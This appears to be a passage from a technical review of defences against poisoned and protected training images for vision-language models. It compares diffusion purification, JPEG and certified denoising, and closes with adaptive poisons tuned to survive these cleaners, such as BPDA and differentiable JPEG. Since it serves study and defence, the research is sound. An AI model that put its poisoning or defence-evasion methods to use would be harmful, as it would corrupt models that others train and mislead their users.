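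A perturbation, however, is a pattern across the whole image. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels holds 338,688 values. If each changes by 8 levels, the perturbation's ℓ2 length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 8·√338,688, or about 4,656 levels. The noise also changes all those values, but its standard deviation along any one direction in image space is still only 43 levels, so the perturbation is about 108 times as long as that. Someone who had both the original photo and the perturbation could therefore tell almost with certainty whether the noisy image contained it.

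| Step t | Noise relative to the picture (grey levels) | Share of the picture's contrast kept | Full perturbation's length divided by the noise | Even shift of 8 over a 14×14 patch, divided by the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 99% | 211 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 43 | 95% | 108 | 2.6 |
| 150 | 66 | 89% | 70 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 122 | 72% | 38 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 437 | 28% | 11 | 0.3 |

The last column is for a perturbation that brightens one colour channel by 8 levels throughout a 14 by 14 pixel patch, a size many vision encoders use. Averaging the 196 values divides the noise by 14, so the shift is still detectable at t=100. A coarse perturbation can therefore remain detectable in a single patch, even to someone who does not know the whole pattern.

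The convergence theorem guarantees little at a practical noise level. For one known photo, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and perturbed versions after noising is half the square of the length ratio, or about 5,800 at t=100, where zero would mean the two were indistinguishable. Across all possible photos, the divergence may be much lower because natural variation can mask the perturbation, but the theorem gives no figure. To reduce the length ratio to 1, the trainer would have to add noise up to about step 840, which would leave the picture with less than 3 per cent of its contrast.

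The rest of the removal therefore depends on what the denoiser has learned about natural images. A simplified linear denoiser illustrates this. Suppose the strength of a pattern varies between natural images with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The best linear estimate of the pattern's strength multiplies the observed strength by s²/(s²+σ²). At σ=43, a fine pattern with s=5 keeps about 1 per cent of its strength, while broad shading with s=100 keeps about 84 per cent. A perturbation made of either pattern shrinks by the same proportion as the pattern itself.

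A trained diffusion model improves on this fixed rule by using the surrounding content, so it can remove speckles from clear sky but keep similar texture in grass. It is unlikely to remove a faint change that looks like real shading, colour or texture. Removal depends on how much the perturbation differs from natural image content, while the amount of noise only sets how much of the picture the model must reconstruct.

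As with JPEG, purification does not have to recover the original pixels, only to break up the attacker's pattern.

### Guidance, latent diffusion and single passes

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off as DiffPure. Guided purification is meant to ease this trade-off by reusing the input image during denoising. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) traces this idea to later variants of DiffPure that steer the reverse process with the attacked image. According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), one such method, MimicDiffusion, measures closeness by Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences.

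Jiang and colleagues call their version joint-conditional diffusion purification. At each reverse step, they compare the partly denoised image x*_t with the input image after adding noise up to the same step, x̃_t. They then shift the mean of the next image by σ_t²(d₁ + d₂), where

d₁ = −λ₁ ∇D_pixel(x*_t, x̃_t) and d₂ = −λ₂ ∇D_perceptual(x*_t, x̃_t).

D_pixel is the mean squared difference between pixels, and D_perceptual is the distance between features that a separate neural network extracts. The gradients ∇ give the direction in which each distance grows, so subtracting them moves the result closer to the input. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each correction. In preliminary experiments, several passes with a small amount of noise worked better than one pass with a large amount.

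Guidance preserves more of the picture, but the input that guides the model still contains the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues accept this because the perturbation changes pixels only slightly. The risk is greater with a feature-collision poison, because the guidance could pull the image back towards the features the attacker chose if the network behind D_perceptual resembles the VLM's vision encoder. Jiang and colleagues did not include a VLM in their experiments.

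All these methods can run directly on pixels. Latent diffusion, used by image generators such as Stable Diffusion, first compresses the image with an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a smaller array and later decodes it. In a common configuration, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four values at each position, 1/48 as many values as the original. The model adds and removes noise in this grid.

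In latent diffusion, the encoder transforms the perturbation before the diffusion process adds noise, and may weaken some patterns and strengthen others. Noise at step 100 therefore no longer has a fixed size in grey levels, as it did in the worked example. The autoencoder also loses detail even if the trainer sets t* to zero. A result for pixel-space diffusion at a given t* does not predict the result for latent diffusion at the same step.

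A trainer can also replace the repeated reverse steps with a single estimate:

x̂ = [x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · n̂(x_t, t)] / √ᾱ_t.

Denoising in one pass approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noised image x_t. This average is usually blurrier than any one of them, but the network runs only once per image. Other one-pass purifiers don't use diffusion and instead pass the image through a restricted code with little capacity for the perturbation.

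### Denoising as a certified defence

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) use the single estimate to defend classifier training sets. They describe the defence in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, which they later retitled *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the result, whereas an ordinary experiment can only show that the attacks someone tried have failed.

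To obtain the guarantee, the trainer makes many copies of the whole training set, each with different random noise, denoises every copy and trains a separate classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on a test image. If at least a share p of such classifiers would choose the leading class, with p above one half, the vote is safe against any change to the training set smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

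where σ is the noise's standard deviation and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reasoning is that if training gives a consistent answer under large random changes to the data, a much smaller change cannot alter the majority, even in the worst direction.

Hong and colleagues highlight a certified radius of 0.1 in ℓ2 length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the changes to all images, so the poisoned images together must stay within this radius. Changing every pixel value of one CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels gives a length of 1.74, more than 17 times the radius. The same change to one image of 336 by 336 pixels gives a length of about 18.3, or 183 times the radius. A change of length 0.1 spread evenly over that larger image would alter each pixel value by only 0.04 grey levels.

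More noise would not close this gap. Even at σ=1, with 99.9 per cent of classifiers in agreement, the formula gives a radius of about 3.1, whereas the perturbations in 50 fully perturbed images of 336 by 336 pixels would have a combined length of more than 900. The guarantee also covers only targeted poisons that act on unaltered test images, not attacks that need a trigger.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier defence that certifies individual test images instead. It reached 71 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5. This limit is also much smaller than a typical poison, because it allows an average change of about a third of a grey level over an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

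Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small classifiers, each in 15 seconds, to draw their full curve of certified accuracy. Fine-tuning a VLM thousands of times would be impractical. A VLM also writes free text, so the trainer would have to turn each response into a vote, for example by checking whether it names Joe Biden. Therefore, no certificate of this kind is available for a normal fine-tuning run.

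Denoising worked much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. Hong and colleagues also tested it without a vote, training on one denoised copy of the data, as a VLM trainer would. The attacker poisoned 500 of 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, or 250 of 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and somewhat larger images. Each cell in the table gives the attacker's ASR, followed by accuracy on ordinary images.

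| Attack on a classifier | No defence | σ=0.1 | σ=0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, ε=16 | 100%; 93.5% | 0%; 93.3% | 0%; 92.7% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10, from scratch, ε=16 | 65%; 92.3% | 9%; 86.5% | 3%; 71.9% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10, from scratch, ℓ2 limit | 71%; 92.2% | 54%; 86.4% | 10%; 72.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning, ε=16 | 100%; 58.8% | 100%; 57.4% | 10–15% ASR |

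Bullseye Polytope is related to feature collision, but surrounds the target image with several poisons in feature space. It failed completely on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The attack's failure is encouraging for VLM fine-tuning, which also starts from a trained model and often keeps the encoder frozen. When the classifier learned from scratch, however, the noise needed to stop Witches' Brew reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points.

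Starting from a classifier pretrained on a large set of other images reduced this loss. Against Witches' Brew at σ=0.25, accuracy then reached 79.0 per cent and the ASR was zero. Pretraining had already weakened the attack, with an ASR of 14 per cent before any purification. A VLM is also pretrained, which may limit the damage from purified images, but it still has to learn from whatever detail those images retain.

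Noise that defeated the Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10 had no effect on the same attack on Tiny ImageNet. This is expected, because doubling an image's width and height doubles the length of a perturbation that uses the full per-pixel budget but leaves the noise along any one direction unchanged. The experiments also used different classifiers and classes, so image size may not be the only reason. Still, a noise level that works on 32-by-32 images may be too weak for a VLM's larger input.

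The effect of denoising also depends on the form of the perturbation. Weak denoising removed much less of the attack in the third row of the table, where the attacker could concentrate the change in some pixels as long as its total ℓ2 length stayed within a limit. Hong and colleagues caution that the large gap between the tiny certified radius and the good practical results may mean that current attacks do not use their full budget. If so, a stronger attack could succeed where these failed.

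### Purifiers trained on the poisoned data

A purifier has to be trained on images, and the person fine-tuning the vision-language model may have none that are known to be clean. PureGen (2024) addresses this by training a generative model on the poisoned dataset. The generative model can be a diffusion model or an energy-based model. An energy-based model gives plausible images low scores, and purification with one moves an image towards lower scores in small, noisy steps. The approach relies on poisons being rare, so that the generative model mainly learns what clean images look like.

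Some members of the same team later replaced the repeated steps with a single pass. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder to turn a 32-by-32 image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. It replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 entries in a learned codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those entries. During training, a discriminator network tries to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards sharp results.

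Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the whole grid holds 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the original image. A small perturbation disappears if it doesn't change which codebook entries are nearest. But as with JPEG's rounding, a small change can switch which entry is selected when a vector lies close to the boundary between two entries.

Branch and colleagues tested their method and PureGen on CIFAR-10 classifiers against two attacks. Gradient Matching is the attack from *Witches' Brew*, and Narcissus plants a trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then accuracy on ordinary images.

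| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00%; 94.84% | 43.95%; 94.89% | 46.00%; 89.84% |
| JPEG | 0.00%; 90.00% | 1.78%; 92.94% | 0.00%; 90.40% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0.00%; 90.93% | 1.64%; 90.99% | 0.00%; 91.53% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.00%; 92.98% | 1.39%; 92.92% | 0.00%; 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00%; 92.80% | 1.64%; 94.61% | 0.00%; 91.43% |

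PureVQ-GAN reduced the attack success rate to between 0 and 1.64 per cent and kept accuracy between 91 and 95 per cent. JPEG stopped the attacks almost as well. The learned purifiers' advantage was in accuracy on ordinary images, where PureVQ-GAN beat JPEG by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The PureGen diffusion model was not always more accurate than JPEG, and was about 2 points less accurate on Narcissus.

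The Narcissus figures may also overstate the effect of cleaning the training set. Branch and colleagues purify test images before classification too, which could remove the trigger. A VLM trainer who cleans only the fine-tuning data would not have that added protection.

For image quality, they report a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error below 2.6 grey levels. It is hard to see how 576 bits could describe varied photos that precisely, and the paper does not specify whether they compared the rebuilt pictures with clean originals or poisoned inputs. The classifier results show that the rebuilt pictures kept enough information to choose one of ten classes, but not that a VLM could still learn to describe them in detail.

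Training the purifier on poisoned data may also work for a VLM dataset with very few poisoned samples. It is less suitable when an owner has protected most of an album, because the purifier could learn the protective perturbation as a normal feature of that person's photos.

### Coarse perturbations and unlearnable images

Unlearnable examples test this harder case because the perturbation covers the entire training set. In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that whoever trains the classifier has a small set of clean images from the same distribution. For CIFAR-10, they train a diffusion model on a clean set 4 per cent the size of the training set. After purification, they convert each image to greyscale with a probability of 0.4 and add light random noise with a standard deviation of about 13 grey levels.

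The greyscale and noise steps proved essential. The table gives classifier accuracy on clean test images, where higher is better for the defence.

| Perturbation | No defence | Diffusion alone | Diffusion, greyscale and noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise (mainly coarse) | 17.6% | 27.5% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Linearly separable patterns (mainly coarse) | 24.5% | 39.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
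| Autoregressive patterns (fine) | 10.6% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| Self-ensemble protection (fine but robust) | 9.0% | 45.0% | 82.9% | 80.9% |
| Average of eight perturbations | 27.3% | 60.18% | 83.82% | 79.3% |

Diffusion alone removed most of the fine autoregressive patterns but did little against the coarse ones. Wang and colleagues explain that random noise absorbs coarse patterns more slowly, which agrees with the patch calculation above. What remained of the self-ensemble perturbations after diffusion resembled the features of the clean pictures, so the classifier could still learn from it.

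With all three steps in place, raising t* from 50 to 100 improved the average from 79.77 to 83.82 per cent, but raising it to 150 reduced the average to 81.63. The extra noise still helped against the self-ensemble perturbations, but it removed useful content from images with the fragile autoregressive patterns. A trainer who does not know which perturbation is present has to choose one setting for all of them. These values of t* do not convert directly to the grey levels calculated earlier, because Wang and colleagues trained their diffusion model with a cosine schedule rather than a linear one.

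Greyscale removes coarse perturbations that act through colour, but it would be a poor addition to visual instruction tuning. If the paired answer says that a car is blue or a traffic light is green, a grey image trains the VLM to state colours that the image does not show. The gain from 60.18 to 83.82 per cent therefore does not show how well diffusion would work for a VLM that needs colour. Nie and colleagues had already noted that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

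The advantage over JPEG also nearly disappeared on larger photos. On ImageNet, the full ECLIPSE defence averaged 62.1 per cent accuracy with one standard classifier across three perturbations and the clean training set, while JPEG averaged 61.9. When the training images were clean, both defences lowered accuracy by similar amounts, from 72.1 per cent to 67.0 with ECLIPSE and 66.2 with JPEG.

Jiang and colleagues got much better results on coarse perturbations using diffusion without a greyscale step. On CIFAR-10, joint-conditional purification raised accuracy from 21.2 to 93.1 per cent for error-minimizing noise and from 15.0 to 92.4 per cent for linearly separable patterns. A classifier trained on clean images reached 95.3 per cent. They trained the diffusion model on 10,000 unprotected images, five times as many as Wang and colleagues had, and improved it by starting from a model already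 trained on other data.

The guidance is only part of the explanation. Jiang and colleagues report 91.0 per cent on error-minimizing noise for AVATAR, which uses no guidance and whose diffusion model was trained on all 50,000 clean originals. In the ECLIPSE experiments, AVATAR scored 27.45 per cent. The studies did not match every setting, but a gap this large suggests that the diffusion model's training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. A weak result for "diffusion" may therefore reflect a weak diffusion model.

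A VLM trainer would probably use a public diffusion model whose training images differ from the fine-tuning set. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on photos of house numbers and used it to purify CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. Accuracy still reached 89.3 per cent for error-minimizing noise, although the purified images were blurrier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was only 52.9 per cent, compared with 66.9 per cent when the diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10. A mismatch appears to reduce accuracy more when a model has to learn finer distinctions, and answers in visual instruction tuning can depend on much finer distinctions than these.

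Jiang and colleagues also tested encoders trained without labels to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image. CLIP's training is closer to this than to ordinary classification, though CLIP matches images with text. For one such encoder on CIFAR-10, purification raised accuracy from 44.9 to 86.6 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent with clean training images. Purification can therefore protect the features an encoder learns as well as the boundary between a few classes. In most VLM fine-tuning, however, the encoder is already trained, which is closer to what Miao and colleagues tested with both JPEG and diffusion.

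## JPEG and diffusion compared on the same fine-tuning task

Miao and colleagues cleaned the same protected photos with JPEG and with DiffPure, then fine-tuned the same VLM on each version. Both methods undid only part of the perturbation's effect. DiffPure did slightly better when each method was used at the better of its two tested settings.

The study, published in March 2026, concerns protective perturbations, so the attacker is the person who fine-tunes the model. The attack success rate (ASR) measures correct answers about the photo owner, so a high ASR after cleaning means the cleaning worked.

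### Protecting an album

The dataset covers seven scenarios. One concerns identity alone, and the others link a person to a possession, classmate, colleague, partner, relative or friend. For the linked scenarios, Miao and colleagues report an identity ASR, which measures how often the model recognises the person, and an affiliation ASR, which measures how often it gives the linked fact. They question the model with both brief and complex prompts. The attacker fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on the private photos and synthetic variations of them.

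The owner's method, DP²-VL, alters each photo within ε=8 over 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent. The part of its loss that pulls the photo's features towards the reversed ones is

L_pull = −log[(cos(z_adv, z_target) + 1)/2 + ξ].

Here z_adv is the altered photo's features after the connector, z_target is the reversed features, and ξ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The cosine starts near −1, where the loss is largest, and the loss approaches zero as z_adv aligns with z_target. During the search, the owner also applies random blur, noise, resizing, cropping and occlusion, but not JPEG or diffusion.

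The protection works well only if it covers nearly the whole album, as the identity results show.

| Share of photos protected | ASR, brief prompts | ASR, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.00% | 95.21% |
| 20% | 84.62% | 89.14% |
| 40% | 83.59% | 85.14% |
| 60% | 58.57% | 75.96% |
| 80% | 50.69% | 66.49% |
| 100% | 2.14% | 7.19% |

### How much each method recovered

The cleaning tests start from the fully protected album. For brief prompts, the protection lowered the identity ASR from 94.00 to 2.14 per cent, a gap of 91.86 points. The share of the gap that a cleaning method closes is

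(ASR after cleaning − ASR with protection) / (ASR without protection − ASR with protection).

| Photos used for fine-tuning | ASR, brief prompts | Gap closed | ASR, complex prompts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.00% | – | 95.21% | – |
| Protected | 2.14% | 0% | 7.19% | 0% |
| Protected, then JPEG at Q=75 | 16.50% | 16% | 19.33% | 14% |
| Protected, then JPEG at Q=50 | 24.40% | 24% | 27.55% | 23% |
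| Protected, then DiffPure, 100 steps | 28.15% | 28% | 31.42% | 28% |
| Protected, then DiffPure, 250 steps | 22.30% | 22% | 26.80% | 22% |

The methods rank in much the same order in the other scenarios, although the ASRs vary widely. Each cell in the next table gives the identity ASR, then the affiliation ASR.

| Cleaning | Friend, brief | Friend, complex | Family, brief | Family, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
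| JPEG, Q=75 | 18.33%; 16.20% | 22.33%; 19.45% | 1.20%; 5.50% | 2.47%; 7.47% |
| JPEG, Q=50 | 28.50%; 24.00% | 31.24%; 27.12% | 3.67%; 8.06% | 6.62%; 10.17% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 32.33%; 28.42% | 36.45%; 31.82% | 5.22%; 10.85% | 9.10%; 13.29% |
| DiffPure, 250 steps | 24.15%; 20.10% | 29.33%; 25.40% | 3.10%; 7.25% | 7.20%; 9.85% |

The seven scenarios and two prompt styles give 26 pairs of results to compare. DiffPure with 100 steps beat JPEG at Q=50 in every pair, by 1.4 to 5.2 points. With 250 steps, DiffPure lost to JPEG at Q=50 in 24 of the 26, so an attacker who used that setting would usually have done better by compressing the images with an ordinary image editor.

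The consistency makes the ranking more credible, but the pairs are not independent, and the tables give no spread across repeated training runs. A test with random noise also suggests caution about small differences. When Miao and colleagues doubled the standard deviation of the noise added to the protected photos from 5 to 10, the ASR for brief prompts fell from 20.09 to 15.00 per cent in the identity scenario but rose in all six others. Since that figure moved 5 points against the general trend, DiffPure's 3.75-point lead over JPEG in the same scenario is weak evidence of a real difference.

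Neither JPEG nor DiffPure restored learning to near-normal levels. The attack success rate (ASR) never exceeded 37 per cent after either method, whereas the attacker reached an identity ASR of 50.69 per cent without any cleaning when a fifth of the album was left unprotected.

### Why more diffusion recovered less

Raising DiffPure from 100 to 250 steps reduced recovery, lowering the ASR in all 26 cases. Miao and colleagues understate this when they describe the stronger setting as giving limited additional recovery. They suggest that this setting distorts the photos and removes cues that the model needs to learn who is in them.

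This explanation fits how diffusion works. If the number of steps is the noise level t* on the usual schedule, 250 steps add nearly three times as much noise as 100, so the denoiser has to generate more of each face. The generated features may look plausible but not match any particular person. Nie and colleagues could use far more noise when a classifier only had to detect glasses, but recognising a particular person takes finer detail.

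The tests also did not identify the best setting for either method. JPEG was still improving when the tests stopped at Q=50, so Q=40 or Q=30 might have recovered more. DiffPure got worse between 100 and 250 steps, and its peak could be at or near 50 or 150 steps. A fair comparison would extend both ranges until each method had clearly passed its peak.

### The blur that beat both

A 5-by-5-pixel Gaussian blur produced a higher identity ASR than either method, 32.40 per cent for brief prompts and 38.60 per cent for complex ones, closing 33 and 36 per cent of the gap. Blur also produced a higher ASR than DiffPure with 100 steps in every linked scenario except friends. This is odd because the owner had prepared the perturbations for blur but not for JPEG or diffusion.

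Miao and colleagues noticed that after heavy blur the model tended to repeat what it had memorised in fine-tuning, whatever image it received. Such a model may name the right person without recognising anyone, and if the test photos all show people from the album, a lucky repetition counts as a success in the ASR. Testing with photos of strangers would show whether the model recognises faces, since a model that does should not attach the owner's name and belongings to someone else.

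Their t-SNE plots of the photos' features support the same conclusion. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar items tend to sit together. Protected photos formed a group apart from clean ones. Blur and JPEG at Q=50 narrowed the separation but left it visible, and DiffPure with 100 steps brought the groups closer to overlapping. So DiffPure seems to have undone more of the feature shift than blur did, even though blur scored higher. However, distances on a t-SNE plot are unreliable, and the plot isn't labeled with the strength of the blur.

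Memorised answers could also have raised the JPEG and DiffPure scores, since both methods remove image detail. Miao and colleagues report memorised answers only for heavy blur, but the ASR alone cannot rule them out with JPEG or DiffPure.

### The missing control

The larger problem is that Miao and colleagues do not report what happens when the attacker cleans unprotected photos in the same way. Let C be the ASR after fine-tuning on unprotected photos that have gone through DiffPure with 100 steps. For brief identity prompts, the shortfall from normal learning then splits into two parts:

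94.00 − 28.15 = (94.00 − C) + (C − 28.15).

The first bracket is the harm from cleaning itself, mainly lost content, and the second is the harm from whatever remains of the perturbation. If C were 90, lost content would account for only 4 of the 65.85 missing points, and DiffPure would have left most of the protection working. If C were 35, lost content would account for 59 points, and DiffPure would have removed nearly all of the protection but made the photos almost useless for this task.

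In the first case, the attacker needs a better way to remove the perturbation, and in the second, a gentler one that preserves the faces. The drop between 100 and 250 steps suggests that lost content matters at the stronger setting, but it is not enough to determine C at either setting.

Other work on VLMs shows that diffusion can seriously damage clean images. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) reports that DiffPure, applied at test time, stopped nearly all attacks that hide instructions in an image but also corrupted text in ordinary images. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) includes the kind of control missing here, though for a database that a VLM searches when answering, not for training data. Without an attack, purifying all 335,135 images with diffusion lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.70. Under an attack with perturbed images, accuracy after purification remained 0.20 below the original level.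 If that level is the same 0.82, purification alone accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 loss.

### A second study, with the control

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, also apply DiffPure and JPEG to VLM training images and compare every result with clean data given the same treatment. Their protection, MMGuard, adds a perturbation within ε=8 to each image and inserts a short trigger of ordinary words into the accompanying question. Both act as shortcuts to the training answer, like the perturbations in unlearnable examples for classifiers.

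MMGuard also acts on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier parts of its input as it writes. In one version, the search for a perturbation and trigger rewards attention from the answer to the trigger and to the most heavily altered image patches. Ordinary test questions and images don't contain the trigger or the alterations, so the attention pattern the model learned doesn't help it answer them.

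Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy on unaltered test questions rather than ASR, and the person training the model wants that accuracy to be high. They tested cleaning on RealWorldQA (everyday scenes), VQA-RAD (medical scans) and DocVQA (documents). After standard transformations, including JPEG and blur, models trained on protected data scored up to about 11 points lower than models trained on clean data with the same transformation. Dedicated purification narrowed the gap to about 4 points, and DiffPure had its strongest effect on the medical scans.

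Diffusion removed more of the protection than an ordinary JPEG pass, the same order that Miao and colleagues found. This does not clearly show that diffusion is better than compression, because the purifiers also included the compression defence from *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, and the paper specifies neither the JPEG quality factor nor DiffPure's noise level.

The remaining 4 points may come from the trigger in the question, which cleaning the image does not remove and which can still mislead the model. When Zhao and colleagues combined the compression defence with a language model that normalised the text, the gap fell below 4 points on all three datasets. The test sets are also small. RealWorldQA has 153 test questions, so 4 points is about six answers, or roughly one standard error at an accuracy near 60 per cent.

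The 4-point gap is also not comparable to the 66-point shortfall in the photo-album study, because a pretrained VLM can already answer many general questions, which limits how much a protection can lower its score. On RealWorldQA, fine-tuning on clean data raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by only 3.9 points, from 53.6 to 57.5 per cent. Performance on the photo-album task depends almost entirely on fine-tuning, because the pretrained model has no information about who appears in a stranger's photos.

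### From a whole album to a few poisons

Both studies concern protections meant to stop a model from learning. Attacks meant to sabotage a model alter far fewer of the images, about 1.4 per cent in the Biden attack by Xu and colleagues and 2 to 5 per cent in the attacks by Jian and Yang.

The trainer's task is in one respect easier than that of the photo thief, who has to bring an album's features back close enough to those of ordinary photos for the model to learn the person's face. To stop the Biden attack, the trainer only has to move the poisons' features away from Trump's, even if the resulting features are useless. DP²-VL may therefore make both cleaning methods look weaker than they would be against a targeted poison.

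Clean images weaken a protective perturbation more than they weaken a targeted attack. In the album study, leaving a fifth of the photos unprotected raised the identity ASR from 2.14 to 50.69 per cent, because the model learned from those photos what the protection was hiding. Clean examples rarely counteract the poison in a targeted attack, so a weak remnant of the perturbation might be harmless in a mixed album but still matter in the attack.

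In the album study, lost content lowers the ASR, which counts against the cleaning method. In a targeted attack, damage to the poisoned images can also lower the ASR, but there a lower ASR makes the defence look better, even though the clean images suffer the same damage. A trainer would have to measure ordinary accuracy separately to notice this damage.

An analysis by Jian and Yang shows why a partial weakening does not translate into a proportional fall in ASR. Let ψ_p be the average strength with which a poison pushes the starting model towards the attacker's answer, ψ_c the same quantity for clean examples, and κ the average push needed to reverse the model's preference. If κ is greater than ψ_c, the average push exceeds κ when ψ_p is greater than κ and the poison rate ρ satisfies

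ρ > (κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ).

If ψ_c is 0, κ is 1 and ψ_p is 50, the attacker needs a poison rate of about 2 per cent. The required rate rises to about 4.2 per cent if cleaning reduces ψ_p to 25, and to 25 per cent if cleaning reduces it to 5. Some poison rate will satisfy the condition unless ψ_p falls to 1 or below. These numbers are illustrative, and the result gives a sufficient condition for preference training under idealised gradient descent, so an attack might succeed at lower rates.

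DiffPure closed 28 per cent of the gap, but this figure cannot be used as the reduction in ψ_p because it measures how much correct learning returned, not how much of an attacker's influence was removed. Measuring that reduction would require a run in which the trainer purifies every image in a set with 1 to 5 per cent targeted poisons, and an identical run without the poisons.

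## Poisons optimized to survive the transformations

Most of the perturbations tested so far came from attackers or photo owners who had not planned for JPEG or diffusion. To make an adaptive poison, the attacker accounts for the trainer's transformation when choosing the pixel changes. Adaptive attacks at test time have removed almost all of JPEG's protective effect and cut the claimed robustness of diffusion purification by more than a third. Adaptive poisoning of a fine-tuning run is less certain to succeed, because the attacker has to release the images before the trainer chooses a transformation.

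### Optimizing the image that leaves the cleaner

An ordinary feature-collision poison has features close to those of a picture the attacker chose. If the trainer cleans the poison first, the VLM receives different features. The adaptive version therefore measures the distance after cleaning:

minimise E_T ‖F(T(x_p)) − F(x_o)‖ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε.

F is again the vision encoder, x_d the original photo, x_p the altered one and x_o the picture to imitate. T is the transformation, and E_T is the average over the versions of T that the trainer might use. The picture x_o does not pass through T, because the photo a user later shows the model has not been cleaned.

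To improve x_p, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each pixel alters this distance. By the chain rule, that depends on how the pixel changes the cleaned image and how the cleaned image changes the features. JPEG's rounding makes the first part useless. Suppose a coefficient is 5 and its quantization step is 24. JPEG stores 0, and would still store 0 if the coefficient were 6 or 11. The calculated slope is therefore zero, and the search cannot use it to find that a coefficient of 13 would be decoded as 24.

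An attacker can replace JPEG's rounding step with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient where the real function is flat. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Shin and Song showed in 2017 that such a differentiable version of JPEG lets an attacker bypass the defence entirely.

A cruder method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In its simple form, the attacker runs the real cleaner but computes gradients as if it had returned the image unchanged. Another form takes the gradients from a neural network trained to imitate the cleaner. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the simple form works better against JPEG than against diffusion. JPEG barely changes an ordinary picture, so the assumption is nearly correct. A diffusion purifier makes structured changes even to clean pictures, so the same assumption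 points the search in the wrong direction.

When a transformation is random, as with cropping or diffusion's added noise, a pixel change that helps the attack under one draw may do nothing under the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradients over several draws and follows the result, a method called expectation over transformation. But the perturbation budget stays the same, so a perturbation that must survive many different transformations will usually be weaker against each of them than one built for that transformation alone.

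### JPEG against an attacker who expects it

Xu and colleagues provide the direct evidence from VLM fine-tuning. Their Shadowcast poisons mostly survived JPEG compression even when they weren't optimized for it. Using Shin and Song's differentiable approximation of JPEG when optimizing the poisons raised the attack success rate in most settings. Optimizing them to withstand random resizing and cropping also strengthened the attack.

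In both tests, the attacker prepared for the right kind of transformation, so the gains apply when the attacker has guessed the trainer's method. The tests do not measure how much a wrong guess would weaken the poison. For example, a poison prepared for Q=75 might lose its effect at Q=40.

Test-time experiments on classifiers show the size of the effect more clearly. Räber and colleagues placed JPEG in front of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and attacked with ε=8. With JPEG in place, the classifier correctly labelled 70.30 per cent of ordinary photos.

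| How the attacker handles JPEG | Accuracy on attacked photos |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60.76% |
| Runs it, but calculates slopes as if it changed nothing | 10.01% |
| Uses a smooth stand-in | 5.19% |
| Uses a network trained to imitate it | 0.24% |

The crudest adaptation causes most of the drop in accuracy, so an attacker does not need an accurate model of JPEG's gradients. The attack in the last row also ran a longer search, so its result does not prove that the imitation network is the best tool. With a longer search, the smooth approximation of JPEG reduced accuracy to 0.02 per cent.

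JPEG was an even weaker defense when the same experiment used a vision transformer, the type of network that many VLMs use as their encoder. Accuracy was 74.80 per cent on ordinary photos and 15.34 per cent when the attacker ignored JPEG. The best adaptive attack reduced it to 0.04 per cent.

Compressing an image many times does not help either. Räber and colleagues tested a defence that applied JPEG 50 times in a row. Accuracy was 67.92 per cent when the attacker calculated gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10 per cent when the attacker calculated them through a single round, close to the 5.50 per cent for JPEG applied once. The extra rounds had made the attacker's gradients less useful without removing much more of the perturbation. This effect, called gradient masking, has misled many evaluations of defences. An attack fails for lack of a usable gradient, and the defender concludes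 that no successful perturbation exists.

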